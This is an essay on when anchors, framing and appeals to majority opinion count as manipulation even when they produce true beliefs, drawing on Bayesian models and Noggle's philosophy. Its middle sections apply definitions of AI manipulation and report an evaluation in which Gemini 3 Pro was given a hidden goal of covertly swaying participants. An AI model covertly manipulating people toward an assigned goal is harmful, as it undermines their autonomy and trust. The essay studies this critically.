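If the reader moves to 0.70, his belief has risen by 0.40, but the evidence warrants a rise of only about 0.09, or about 23% of that. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to warrant the whole rise. Under the third clause, the fact-checker's remark is therefore a nudge, even though it also gives the reader a reason to believe the claim. Because the claim is true, the unwarranted part of the rise brings his belief closer to the truth.

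The calculation so far assumes that the reader learns only what his town believes. But the fact-checker chose to tell him, and her choice is further evidence if he knows how she makes such choices. Suppose she is *s* times as likely to mention a real majority when the claim is true as when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 × *s*.

| What the reader knows about when she mentions a majority | Likelihood ratio | Bayesian benchmark | Share of the shift to 0.70 that is warranted |
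|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often for true and false claims | 1.5 | 0.39 | 23% |
| Twice as often for true claims | 3 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Four times as often for true claims | 6 | 0.72 | All of it |
| Only for true claims | Infinite | 1 | All of it |

In the last row, hearing the cue from her means the claim must be true. A reader who knows this should be certain of the claim unless he had already ruled it out entirely, so a belief of 0.70 is too cautious. But if he thinks she quotes popular opinion mainly when she has no better evidence, *s* may be less than 1. At *s* = 0.5, the benchmark falls to 0.24, and her remark should make him more doubtful than he was.

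The reader in case C doesn't know why she chose the cue, so the first row is the natural one for him. She may know that she uses it only for true claims, but he doesn't have that knowledge as evidence. She could give him the missing reason by telling him her policy, if he has grounds to believe her.

### How far the test can settle the question

Measured this way, exploitation is a matter of degree. Piedrahita and Vermaire speak of a significant mismatch between effect and reason, but set no threshold. A shift that is 23% warranted seems a clear mismatch, while one that is 90% warranted may not be worth objecting to. Whether a sentence exploits a bias also varies from person to person. A neighbour who starts at 0.30, hears the same sentence and moves to 0.39 has simply responded to evidence. A fact-checker who publishes the sentence to thousands of readers may nudge some of them and inform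 others. The small average shifts in belief in the climate-consensus experiment may be no larger than the evidence warranted.

In practice, people rarely know the likelihood ratio. The figure of 1.5 would be right if everyone in the town had copied one person who judges such claims correctly 60% of the time. If 101 townspeople had instead judged the claim independently, each with the same 60% accuracy, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Grundmann cites when he grants that agreement can be evidence. The likelihood ratio would then be nearly 50 and the benchmark about 0.95, so the reader's move to 0.70 would be too small. Real towns fall between these two cases. Levy thinks people seldom repeat claims without checking whether they are plausible, which would make a majority stronger evidence than a single source, but nobody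 has measured this for the reader's town.

The size of a shift also cannot show what caused it. Suppose the reader knows that the fact-checker mentions majorities four times as often for true claims, but raises his belief to 0.70 only because he wants to fit in. The evidence would warrant the shift without explaining it, so her remark would still be a nudge under the third clause. The Bayesian benchmark limits how much of a shift reasons could explain, but does not measure how much they do explain. One way to find out is to tell him later that the poll of his town was invented. If his belief falls back to about 0.30, he was probably treating the poll as evidence, but if it stays at 0.70, something else is supporting it.

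Finally, the calculation takes the reader's starting belief of 0.30 as given, but he might hold it only because he has ignored good evidence he already has. Piedrahita and Vermaire use the term "enabling nudges" for nudges that correct this kind of failure. In their example, Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that would stop you from drawing a conclusion your evidence supports, and Zuzu removes it. Zuzu's intervention is a nudge because she gives you no new evidence, but you still end up believing the conclusion because of your evidence for it. They consider enabling nudges easier to justify than nudges that exploit irrationality, though possibly still patronising. The fact-checker's remark would be an enabling nudge if it led the reader to look again at evidence he had dismissed, but not if he just adopted his neighbours' opinion.

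Even a fully proportionate response might not rule out manipulation. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, and that this creates a separate worry that the nudge's designer can rely on their good reasoning to serve the designer's own ends. James did something similar to his cousin Jacques, using only strong arguments.

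## How formal definitions of AI manipulation classify these cues

James manipulated Jacques with good arguments because he stood to gain an inheritance. An AI system can have a similar incentive, because its developers train it toward an objective and changing someone's beliefs can count as progress toward that objective. Early definitions of AI manipulation start from this incentive.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, consider AI systems that act only by producing text. They call a system's message manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that:

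1. benefits the system; and
2. comes about because the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state, or put them under pressure by attaching a cost to not doing what the system says.

Any one of the three causes in clause 2 is enough.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does not settle on a definition of manipulation, but sets out four features that one might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

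El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, leave out incentive and intent. On their definition, an AI output is manipulative if:

1. it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
2. it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information; and
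3. it is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

To apply these definitions, suppose AI systems replace the tutor, the health service and the fact-checker in cases A, B and C, and nothing else changes.

### What the system gains and intends

Kenton and colleagues judge benefit by the system's training objective, so that their definition covers systematic manipulation and leaves out mere errors. Whether the three cues meet this condition therefore depends on what the developers reward. If they reward the AI tutor whenever a student answers correctly, the student's move to 100 benefits the tutor, and the anchor meets the condition. If they reward it only for clear explanations, the anchor has the same effect on the student but doesn't benefit the tutor, so it isn't manipulative. A system trained to spread true beliefs therefore meets the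 condition, while one that gains nothing from what people believe does not.

Carroll and colleagues point out that judging a system by its objective alone can mislead, because a model may learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. They also describe a drawback of some researchers' proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to "manipulate students' beliefs" for the better, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it.

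Intent is present in all three cases, since each speaker picks the cue for its effect. This includes the health service, even though it had to word the risk somehow. Carroll and colleagues cite an account on which a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. The health service could have said "1 in 1,000", so on this account it intended the wording it used. Kenton and colleagues don't require intent. Their definition could cover an AI tutor that stumbled on anchors by trial and error and kept using them because they worked.

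### Whether the listener can think about the influence

Kenton and colleagues take the idea of bypassed deliberation from philosophy and admit that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing. The anchor in case A is the clearest example, because the tutor relies on the influence of a number and offers no argument. The wording in case B bypasses deliberation only if patients are not treating it as a sign of what the health service thinks. Case C is mixed, because the town's opinion justifies about 23% of the reader's shift.

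*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this criterion covers both too much and too little. Testimony and mental shortcuts can work without conscious reasoning, but relying on them is often sensible, as Levy also argues. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reasoning. Kenton and colleagues include pressure as a separate cause, but their definition requires the penalty for disagreeing to come from the AI system. In case C, any such penalty would come from the neighbours.

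Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. The listeners in cases A, B and C don't know why the speaker chose the cue, so all three cues are covert to some degree. How much a person must be unaware of is an open question. The reader in case C presumably knows that a fact-checker wants to convince him, but not that she mentioned his neighbours because majorities sway people.

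A speaker can use the same cue without being covert. The tutor could tell the student that her guesses tend to be too low, so he is about to name a number that is too high. If she agreed, Carroll and colleagues would call this persuasion, even if the number then moved her estimate as far as before.

### Whether the listener ends up worse off

The truth of the resulting belief can matter only to the conditions about faults and harm. Kenton and colleagues don't say exactly what makes a mental state faulty. None of the three listeners has a faulty belief if only false beliefs count as faulty, but all three may have one if true beliefs held for poor reasons also count. A true belief doesn't exempt the speaker if the cue bypassed deliberation, which is enough by itself. Kenton and colleagues want to know about such influence even when it benefits the person, and they concede that their definition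 may also cover stories that play on emotions and jokes that briefly mislead.

Their separate definition of deception does refer to truth. A message is deceptive if the person's response benefits the system and would be appropriate if the message meant X, but X is false. The statements in cases B and C are true, so they don't count as deceptive. The tutor's question may count as deceptive if it works as a hint that the answer is near 175.

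Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. By this definition, a cue that moves a student from a guess of 50 to believing 100 leaves her better off if she would otherwise have kept her guess, but it may leave her worse off if she would otherwise have learned how to work out the answer. Carroll and colleagues add that one could consider even helpful nudges harmful because they override autonomy, in which case a cue could be harmful even if it led to a true belief.

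El-Sayed and colleagues require manipulation to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of decision-making, so a cue that improves the quality of someone's decision still meets this condition if it weakens their autonomy. Their catalogue of persuasive techniques includes anchoring, describing treatments by survival or mortality, and telling people what most others do, which covers the cues in all three cases. But they also note that anyone who presents information has to structure it, and that this becomes manipulative when, for example, it uses a bias to hide the most relevant facts. The health service's wording is the least likely of the three to count as manipulative, because it hides nothing: a patient can work out the 1 in 1,000 from the 999.

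| Condition | Case A: anchor | Case B: frame | Case C: majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit or incentive (Kenton and colleagues; Carroll and colleagues) | Met if training rewards correct beliefs | Met if training rewards correct beliefs | Met if training rewards correct beliefs |
| Bypassed deliberation (Kenton and colleagues) | Met | Met unless patients treat the wording as advice | Partly met |
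| Faulty mental state (Kenton and colleagues) | Met only if a true belief can be faulty | Met only if a true belief can be faulty | Met only if a true belief can be faulty |
| Pressure from the system (Kenton and colleagues) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Intent and covertness (Carroll and colleagues) | Met | Met | Met |
| Harm (Carroll and colleagues) | Depends on the alternative | Not met, unless lost autonomy counts | Depends on the alternative |
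| Exploiting a bias (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Degraded decision-making (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Probably met | Doubtful | Probably met |

El-Sayed and colleagues also rank six groups of techniques by risk of harm. Conformity pressure belongs to the second most risky group, and anchors and frames to the second least risky. Case C therefore ranks as riskier than case A, although the town's opinion in case C is some evidence for the claim and the tutor's anchor in case A may be a misleading hint. El-Sayed and colleagues use the ranking only to decide which techniques to address first, and they don't consider it exact.

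### What recent definitions have kept

Recent studies still draw on the 2023 account, but they look for particular manipulative tactics in conversations, which is easier than working out what a model's training rewarded. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, cites Carroll and colleagues in defining manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. It divides manipulative behaviour into 15 strategies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats covertness as common in manipulation, but its basic definition includes only the exploitation of vulnerabilities in judgment.

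Neither definition requires a harmful result. Under the four features from 2023, the absence of harm was the most likely reason to exempt a cue that leads to the truth, so under the newer definitions it is harder to argue that such a cue is not manipulation.

### A model of a biased listener

These definitions don't measure how much of a change in belief is due to a bias. Economists have a model that can. In the standard theory of persuasion, a sender chooses what information a receiver will get, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule. In 2022, the economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang replaced this receiver with a biased one. As Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, explains, the biased receiver forms a belief as if she first worked out the Bayesian benchmark and then distorted it:

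belief held = *D*(starting belief, Bayesian benchmark)

The function *D* describes the person's bias. For a perfect Bayesian, *D* returns the benchmark unchanged. For someone who underreacts to evidence, it may return a belief partway between the starting belief and the benchmark. Another version, which goes back to the economist David Grether, works with odds:

new odds = (starting odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

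Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. If β is above 1, the person overreacts to new information. If α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they already believed, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The reader in case C moved from 0.30 to 0.70 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With α at 1, this fits a β of about 4.2. He reacted to one town's opinion about as strongly as a Bayesian would to four such towns that had independently reached the same view.

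More recent work extends the model to a series of messages. A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whether information arrives all at once or in stages, but a biased receiver may not. Kobayashi shows that a sender can gain from base-rate neglect by first sending a message that contains no information. Suppose someone has a starting belief of 0.30 and an α of 0.5. An empty message moves his belief to about 0.40, slightly further than the town's opinion would move a Bayesian's. If the claim is true, the message has made his belief more accurate without giving him any information.

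Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that repetition can also help the sender. Suppose a person's belief starts at 0.30 and always moves only halfway to the benchmark. A conclusive proof would make a Bayesian certain the first time he saw it, but it moves this person to 0.65 on the first showing, about 0.83 on the second, and about 0.91 on the third.

As it stands, the model doesn't fit cases A and B. Two wordings that give a patient the same information have the same Bayesian benchmark, so *D* returns the same belief for both, and the model can't produce a pure framing effect. An anchor that carries no information also wouldn't change the student's belief. To represent these cues, *D* would have to depend on the message itself as well as on the benchmark.

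### An exploitation test

With that change, the model can be used to test whether a speaker is exploiting a bias. The speaker is doing so if they chose a message because the belief it produces differs from the Bayesian benchmark for that message. This test is a reconstruction, and none of these economists proposes it as a definition of manipulation. One way to apply it is to imagine a listener whose belief would match the benchmark. If the speaker would not have sent that listener the same message, the difference was part of the reason for choosing it.

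The fact-checker in case C wants the reader to accept the claim, but a Bayesian reader would only reach a probability of 0.39 and would still doubt it. The test flags her remark if she would have shown a Bayesian reader the evidence instead. Her remark passes if she would have mentioned the majority anyway because she considered it relevant, even though the real reader's belief shifts just as much.

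The tutor's anchor fails whether or not it is a hint. If the question tells the student nothing, the benchmark is still 50, and the tutor relies entirely on a bias to move her estimate from there to 100. If the question is a hint, the benchmark is well above 100, and the tutor relies on her underreacting to it. The health service's wording fails if the service chose it to reassure patients more than its apparent opinion would justify.

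Truth is not a criterion in the test, so someone could apply the test to case C without knowing whether the claim was true, as long as they knew the reader's starting belief, the strength of the evidence and the fact-checker's reasons.

In its simplest form, the test flags too much. A teacher who repeats a conclusive proof because her student underreacts to it would not repeat it to a Bayesian, so the test flags the repetition, even though it brings the student's belief closer to what the evidence supports. A narrower test could flag only messages that a speaker chooses in order to move the listener's belief further from what the evidence supports. That test would still flag the fact-checker but not the teacher.

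### What exploitation does to accuracy

We score the accuracy of a belief by its squared error, the square of the difference between the belief and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. The table gives the reader's score in case C if the claim is true, and his average score if the fact-checker uses the same cue for many claims, only 39% of which are true.

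| Reader's belief | Squared error if the claim is true | Average squared error if 39% of the claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before the cue) | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.39 (Bayesian benchmark) | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 (after the cue) | 0.09 | 0.33 |

If the claim is true, the cue reduces the reader's error from 0.49 to 0.09. The evidence alone would have reduced it only to 0.37, so most of the improvement comes from the reader's overreaction.

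The result reverses if the fact-checker mentions every local majority, whether or not the claim is true. If the reader's starting belief of 0.30 is right on average, 39% of the claims his town accepts will be true. His average error is then 0.33, which is higher than if he had never heard the cue, and higher than the 0.24 he would have had if he had responded as a Bayesian.

For this reader, overreacting beats the Bayesian response only if more than about 55% of the claims are true. His bias makes him more accurate in case C only because the fact-checker knows which claims are true and uses the cue for those. The exploitation test gives the same answer under both policies if she has the same reason for choosing the cue. The reader can't tell which policy she follows, so he can't tell whether his overreaction is helping him.

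### When the sender knows the bias

A sender who takes account of a receiver's bias can also benefit the receiver. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) prove that a receiver who moves only a fixed fraction of the way from the starting belief to the benchmark does at least as well on average with the sender's information as without it. If part of the move is enough to make a new action look better, the full move would make it look better still, so the receiver never switches to a new action on evidence that is too weak. This reasoning doesn't apply to the reader in case C, because he overreacts.

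Whether the receiver gains from the sender's knowledge of the bias is less clear. Pan and colleagues give an example that we can describe as a bet on an event with a 10% chance. The receiver can:

- do nothing, for a payoff of 0;
- make a small bet, which wins 4 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't; or
- make a large bet, which wins 54 or loses 51.

The small bet becomes worthwhile at a belief of 0.2 and the large one at 0.5. The sender wants the receiver to bet as much as possible, whatever happens.

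A sender who thinks the receiver is a Bayesian designs a signal that sometimes raises the benchmark to 0.5. But a receiver who moves a fifth of the way from the prior to the benchmark reaches 0.18 and does nothing. A sender who knows about this bias uses a stronger signal, which appears less often but raises the benchmark to 0.6. The receiver then reaches 0.2 and makes the small bet, which is a good bet given the evidence.

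If the receiver instead moves a third of the way, the original signal is strong enough to produce the small bet. A sender who knows this weakens the signal until it is just strong enough, with a benchmark of 0.4, which leaves the receiver worse off.

| How far the receiver moves toward the benchmark | Receiver's average payoff if the sender assumes a Bayesian | Receiver's average payoff if the sender knows the bias |
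|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0 | 0.33 |
| One third | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In both rows, the informed sender adjusts the signal to the receiver's bias for the sender's own purposes. The simple exploitation test flags both signals, because the sender would have sent a Bayesian receiver a different signal. An outcome test based on the receiver's payoff flags only the second.

Pan and colleagues also show that a sender can learn the receiver's bias over repeated rounds by watching what the receiver does, while giving up very little. This suggests that an AI system could adapt to one person's bias without measuring it directly. But their result assumes that the bias stays fixed and that the sender knows the receiver's preferences. Measurements of how strongly individuals respond to anchors are also unreliable, so an AI tutor might not be able to learn a student's bias this way.

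### What Google DeepMind's evaluation measured

The 2026 evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues is the largest of these studies to test people directly, with nine studies and 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Following El-Sayed and colleagues, they treat process harm as automatic, so a manipulative cue counts as harmful even if it leads to a true belief. They also measure process and outcome separately, so they can check whether manipulative cues change minds.

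Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of swaying them in a particular direction. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it the goal without mentioning cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

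The researchers used another AI model to identify manipulative cues in the public policy conversations. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when it hadn't. Both versions changed policy opinions more than the cards did, but the version told to use the cues did not do significantly better than the other. Results on other topics were mixed, with explicit instructions to manipulate making the model better at strengthening existing opinions about investments and at reversing opinions about supplements.

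Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their environment. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting. But they don't support counting manipulative cues to predict belief change.

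The list of eight cues includes pressure to conform, which might cover the fact-checker's remark in case C. It doesn't include anchors or frames. Akbulut and colleagues consider exploiting a bias a form of manipulation, but a model could do this with the tutor's anchor or the health service's wording without adding to its count of manipulative cues.

The scoring does not depend on whether the resulting belief is true. It measures whether participants moved toward the model's assigned goal, either by holding their original view more strongly or by crossing the midpoint of the scale. The model argued for a policy with some participants and against it with others, and movement in the assigned direction counted as success either way. The funds and supplements were fictional, so there was no fact about which fund would earn more or which supplement would work better. Akbulut and colleagues use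 this movement as a stand-in for harmful outcomes, partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical. They acknowledge that good arguments, as well as manipulative cues, can contribute to it.

The evaluation therefore can't show how often manipulative cues lead people to the truth, or whether they do so better than honest evidence. To find out, researchers would need questions with known answers and a score, such as squared error, that measures how close people's final beliefs are to those answers.

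## Manipulation as making someone fall short of an ideal

Squared error measures how far a belief falls short of the truth. In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) also defines manipulation by a shortfall, but truth is only one of his standards. He starts from eight cases, including a swindler's lie, an advertiser's imagery and an adult who sulks to get his way. In another, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly trained him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped toward the door. Some of these cases involve no deception, so Noggle looks for something else they share.

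He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that someone else can move, and holds that each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the true ones that are relevant to the situation. Desires should match the person's own judgment about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to whatever matters most in it. On this ideal-deviation account, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

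Few people have ideal beliefs, so Noggle adds in a note that the manipulator must try to move the person further from the ideal than they already are. The ideal is the one the influencer has in mind for that person, so trying to lead someone away from it is manipulation even if the influencer is wrong about what is ideal.

Noggle thinks it is a mistake to define manipulation by a list of techniques, because the same technique can lead people toward an ideal or away from it. Suppose a speaker describes a famine in vivid detail so that the listener will feel sad enough to give the victims' suffering the importance it deserves. The speaker is working on the listener's emotions but moving them toward an ideal, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". An anchor, a frame or a report of what others think could therefore be either manipulation or counselling. Whether cases A, B and C are manipulation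 depends on which ideal we apply.

### Truth, relevance and sound reasoning

By the ideal of truth, none of the three speakers manipulates anyone, since each is trying to bring the listener closer to the truth.

On Noggle's account, the speakers are not manipulating anyone because of their aim, whatever the result. Noggle models manipulation on lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement. Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's story who accidentally tells his captors the truth while trying to mislead them, therefore manipulates them. A fact-checker who used a local majority to spread a false claim that she believed would not be manipulating anyone, at least by the ideal of truth.

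If the anchor works as a misleading hint, however, the tutor is trying to lead the student to the right answer by giving a false idea of what he thinks it is. Noggle discusses a similar case in a note on benevolent manipulation, where one person puts another into a non-ideal state in order to move her to an ideal one. He counts this as manipulation but thinks it may be permissible when the person could not otherwise reach the ideal state, depending on how important that state is and how bad the intermediate one is. The tutor could hardly use this defence, because he could have taught the student how to work out the answer.

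The ideal of relevance is less favourable to the tutor. Noggle holds that a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. He counts red herrings as manipulation even when they are true. The number 175 has no bearing on the quantity the student is estimating, but the tutor wants it to affect her estimate.

The tutor might have a defence if Mussweiler and Strack are right that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If the student guessed 50 because she had overlooked relevant facts she already knew, the tutor's question would draw her attention to them, which Noggle would call counselling. But if she simply starts from 175 and stops adjusting too soon, her answer changes only because of an irrelevant number. Neither explanation of anchoring is well established, so the tutor has little basis for claiming that he meant to direct her attention to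 relevant facts.

Relevance is less of a problem for the health service and the fact-checker. The rate of side effects is clearly relevant to whether a treatment is safe. The town's opinion is also relevant if, as assumed earlier, its people accept more of the true claims than of the false ones.

However, Noggle's "if and only if" also covers leaving out relevant facts. One of his cases is a charity that doesn't tell donors how much of their money goes to overhead, including large salaries. The fact-checker leaves out the evidence for the claim, but the reader wasn't attending to that evidence before, so her omission moves him no further from the ideal. It would count against her if she mentioned the majority to stop him from looking for the evidence himself.

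Noggle thinks social cues can be manipulative. His examples in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) are the use of social proof in Nazi Germany and in Jim Jones's People's Temple, though he sees nothing deceptive in the technique. The ideal of relevance may not distinguish these examples from case C, because what a crowd does is often at least weak evidence about what is right. A better test is how far the crowd's influence exceeded the evidence it provided.

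A third ideal is that people reason soundly and so believe things in proportion to their evidence. If the reader's starting belief in case C matched his evidence, his final belief is 0.31 above the Bayesian benchmark, even though it is closer to the truth. By this ideal, the fact-checker manipulates him if she means to produce that overreaction. The tutor's anchor also counts as manipulation, as does the health service's wording to the extent that it is meant to reassure patients more than the evidence warrants.

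Parmer points out that many heuristics are good rules to reason with. A looser standard of sound reasoning might only require following a rule that usually works, such as trusting what most people around you believe. By that standard, the reader in case C may be reasoning soundly even though he overshoots the benchmark.

### From faulty beliefs to faulty processes

Noggle's 1996 paper has no example of someone reaching a true belief through faulty reasoning. His remarks on counselling suggest that he would not count it as manipulation to lead someone to such a belief, because there he judges influence by the direction in which the influencer means to move the person. But other passages suggest that he would. Noggle compares his view with that of the philosopher Claudia Mills, who defines manipulation as the attempt to persuade by bad reasons, and he says that the two views are parallel, or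 nearly so, for beliefs. They would differ whenever someone used a bad reason to support a true conclusion, unless relying on a bad reason already falls short of an ideal.

One of Noggle's examples about emotion also fits this second reading. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, hoping anxiety will make her give in. Noggle calls this manipulation because the layoffs are irrelevant to the decision. His explanation would still apply if Jack's family were the better choice.

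Noggle's later work pays more attention to how an influence operates. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he argues that a nudge that makes a fact stand out is manipulative if the fact stands out more than its relevance and importance to the decision warrant, but not if the nudge merely highlights a true and important fact. Relevance is now a matter of degree, so the fact-checker can no longer defend herself by pointing out that the town's opinion is relevant. She would be manipulating the reader if she made that opinion seem more important than it is.

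This is close to Piedrahita and Vermaire's test for a doxastic nudge, which compares a cue's effect with its rational force. But Noggle's 2018 standard concerns attention, and a reader could give his neighbours' opinion no more attention than it deserves and still draw too strong a conclusion from it. In case B, whether the wording overemphasises the 999 patients without severe side effects depends on how much attention the remaining risk deserves.

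Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, redefines manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake, so that it covers pressure as well as trickery. He argues that manipulative pressure works only on people who act akratically (against their own better judgment). In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the mistake can be in a person's mental states or in their mental processes. The student in case A ends up with no false belief about the quantity, but she makes a mistake in a mental process when she lets an irrelevant number move her estimate. On this version, the tutor may have manipulated her even though her belief is true.

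The philosopher Massimo Renzo makes a similar point about action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a manipulator can make people fall short by getting them to do the wrong thing, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Believing a true claim for the wrong reason seems to be the same kind of failure.

A case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill also supports including processes. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a nurse persuades a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill considers this manipulation, although the medicine greatly reduces his risk of another heart attack. If the patient already believes he should take it, the nurse has brought his desire into line with his own judgment, as Noggle's ideal for desires requires. Her method still seems wrong, because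 wanting to please a nurse is a weak reason to take heart medicine. Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but adds a condition about the target's self-interest.

Noggle's treatment of pressure fits case C less well. A reader who accepts the claim aloud only to avoid trouble with his neighbours may be making a sensible decision rather than acting against his better judgment (akrasia). Cohen also doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. He and Noggle continued their dispute in a 2026 debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

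A further objection, from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, is that a benevolent nudger wants people to do or believe a particular thing, not to go wrong in doing so. Any fault in their reasoning is only a side effect. Klenk therefore prefers to define manipulation by the influencer's lack of care about giving people reasons. By this argument, the tutor does not manipulate the student under Noggle's 1996 definition, because he is trying to get her to believe 100, not to reason badly.

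This works better for the health service than for the tutor. The service would presumably be just as happy if patients were reassured by thinking carefully about the figures. But the tutor's plan fails unless the student gives weight to a number that has no bearing on the answer, so her mistake is his means of getting her to 100. People normally intend the means they choose, even when they would have preferred other means. The tutor could still reply that he intends her mistake as a step in his plan but not as a fault, and Noggle's talk of leading people astray doesn't settle which kind of intention manipulation requires.

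Adding processes to the account doesn't help with James, since his cousin Jacques reasoned without error. If James believed his own arguments against God's existence, he led Jacques toward what he considered true and relevant, so Noggle's account seems to imply that this wasn't manipulation. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, which defends Noggle against a challenge from Gorin, holds that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. That would explain what James did wrong if he hid his hopes of an inheritance, but the fault would then lie in what Jacques believed about James, not in how Jacques reasoned about God.

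### When the listener is already biased

The calculation for case C took the reader's starting belief of 0.30 as reasonable. Suppose instead that he has been ignoring good evidence, and that what he already knows supports a belief of 0.70. Adding the town's opinion, with its likelihood ratio of 1.5, raises the benchmark to about 0.78:

new odds = (7 / 3) × 1.5 = 3.5

new probability = 3.5 / (1 + 3.5) ≈ 0.78

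The fact-checker's remark moves his belief from 0.30 to 0.70 and shrinks the gap between it and his evidence from 0.40 to about 0.08. If the ideal is only that a belief should match the evidence, her remark moves him toward it and so is counselling.

But he may now have two faults that nearly cancel. He is still ignoring his evidence, and he is also overreacting to his neighbours. Correcting the first fault would reveal the second. Suppose he later properly weighs the evidence he had ignored, but still reacts to his town's opinion as though its likelihood ratio were about 5.44.

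new odds = (7 / 3) × 5.44 ≈ 12.7

new probability = 12.7 / (1 + 12.7) ≈ 0.93

He is now much more confident than the evidence warrants, and the person who helped him face that evidence has made the mismatch worse. So if the ideal concerns what a belief is based on, as well as how well it matches the evidence, a counter-bias adds a fault even when it brings the belief closer to what the evidence supports.

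A speaker can avoid this by removing the original fault, as Zuzu does in Piedrahita and Vermaire's example when she takes away a distraction. Similarly, in Noggle's famine example, the listener pays too little attention to the victims' suffering, and the speaker corrects this by drawing attention to it. Frightening the listener about something unrelated might make him equally generous, but it would leave his indifference in place.

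Levy has defended "nudges to reason", which aim to make people more receptive to evidence. He argues that they respect autonomy, but Keeling, in *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics*, replies that he has not shown this. Keeling's objection bears on whether such nudges are permissible, but it doesn't show that they are manipulative on Noggle's account, because someone who becomes more receptive to evidence has moved toward the ideal.

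It is also open to interpretation what the person should be compared with. Noggle's note compares them with how they were before the influence, while Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, compares them with how they would otherwise have been. Suppose the student has guessed 50 but is about to work out that the answer is 100, and the tutor interrupts with an anchor of 150, knowing that she will settle on 90. Her answer is then closer to the truth than her guess was, but further from it than the answer she would have reached without him.

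Werner's comparison seems better, since someone who distracts a buyer just as she is about to notice a defect is manipulating her, even though her belief about the goods hasn't changed. The comparison also gives more weight to what the influencer could have done instead. A tutor who uses an anchor when he could have explained the method may leave the student with the same answer a lesson would have given her, but no good reason to believe it.

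### Whose ideals count

Noggle considers whether the ideals should be objective, the listener's own, or the influencer's. He has little hope for objective ideals because reasonable people disagree about which facts are relevant and whether, say, anger or annoyance is appropriate. If the listener's ideals were the standard, people could often manipulate others without knowing it. He therefore uses the influencer's ideals, so that at least the influencer can tell whether an act is manipulative.

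This could mean that two tutors who use the same anchor get different verdicts. One thinks that only the right answer matters, while the other thinks students should have good reasons for their answers. If each tutor's own ideals apply, only the second is manipulating the student. Werner reads this more narrowly and suggests that Noggle was probably worried about how to apply general ideals, such as relevance, in a particular situation, not about the ideals themselves. On that reading, the first tutor can't excuse himself by caring only about right answers, since he too knows that 175 is irrelevant.

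Either way, a sincere but mistaken influencer does not manipulate, and Noggle accepts this implication. He says that a racist who stirs up racial fears he thinks are justified isn't manipulating his audience, but may be doing something worse. Gillian Brock suggested as a counterexample an advertiser who sincerely believes that a product deserves the feelings the advertisement arouses. Noggle replies that this advertiser is not a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. Both may deserve criticism on other grounds.

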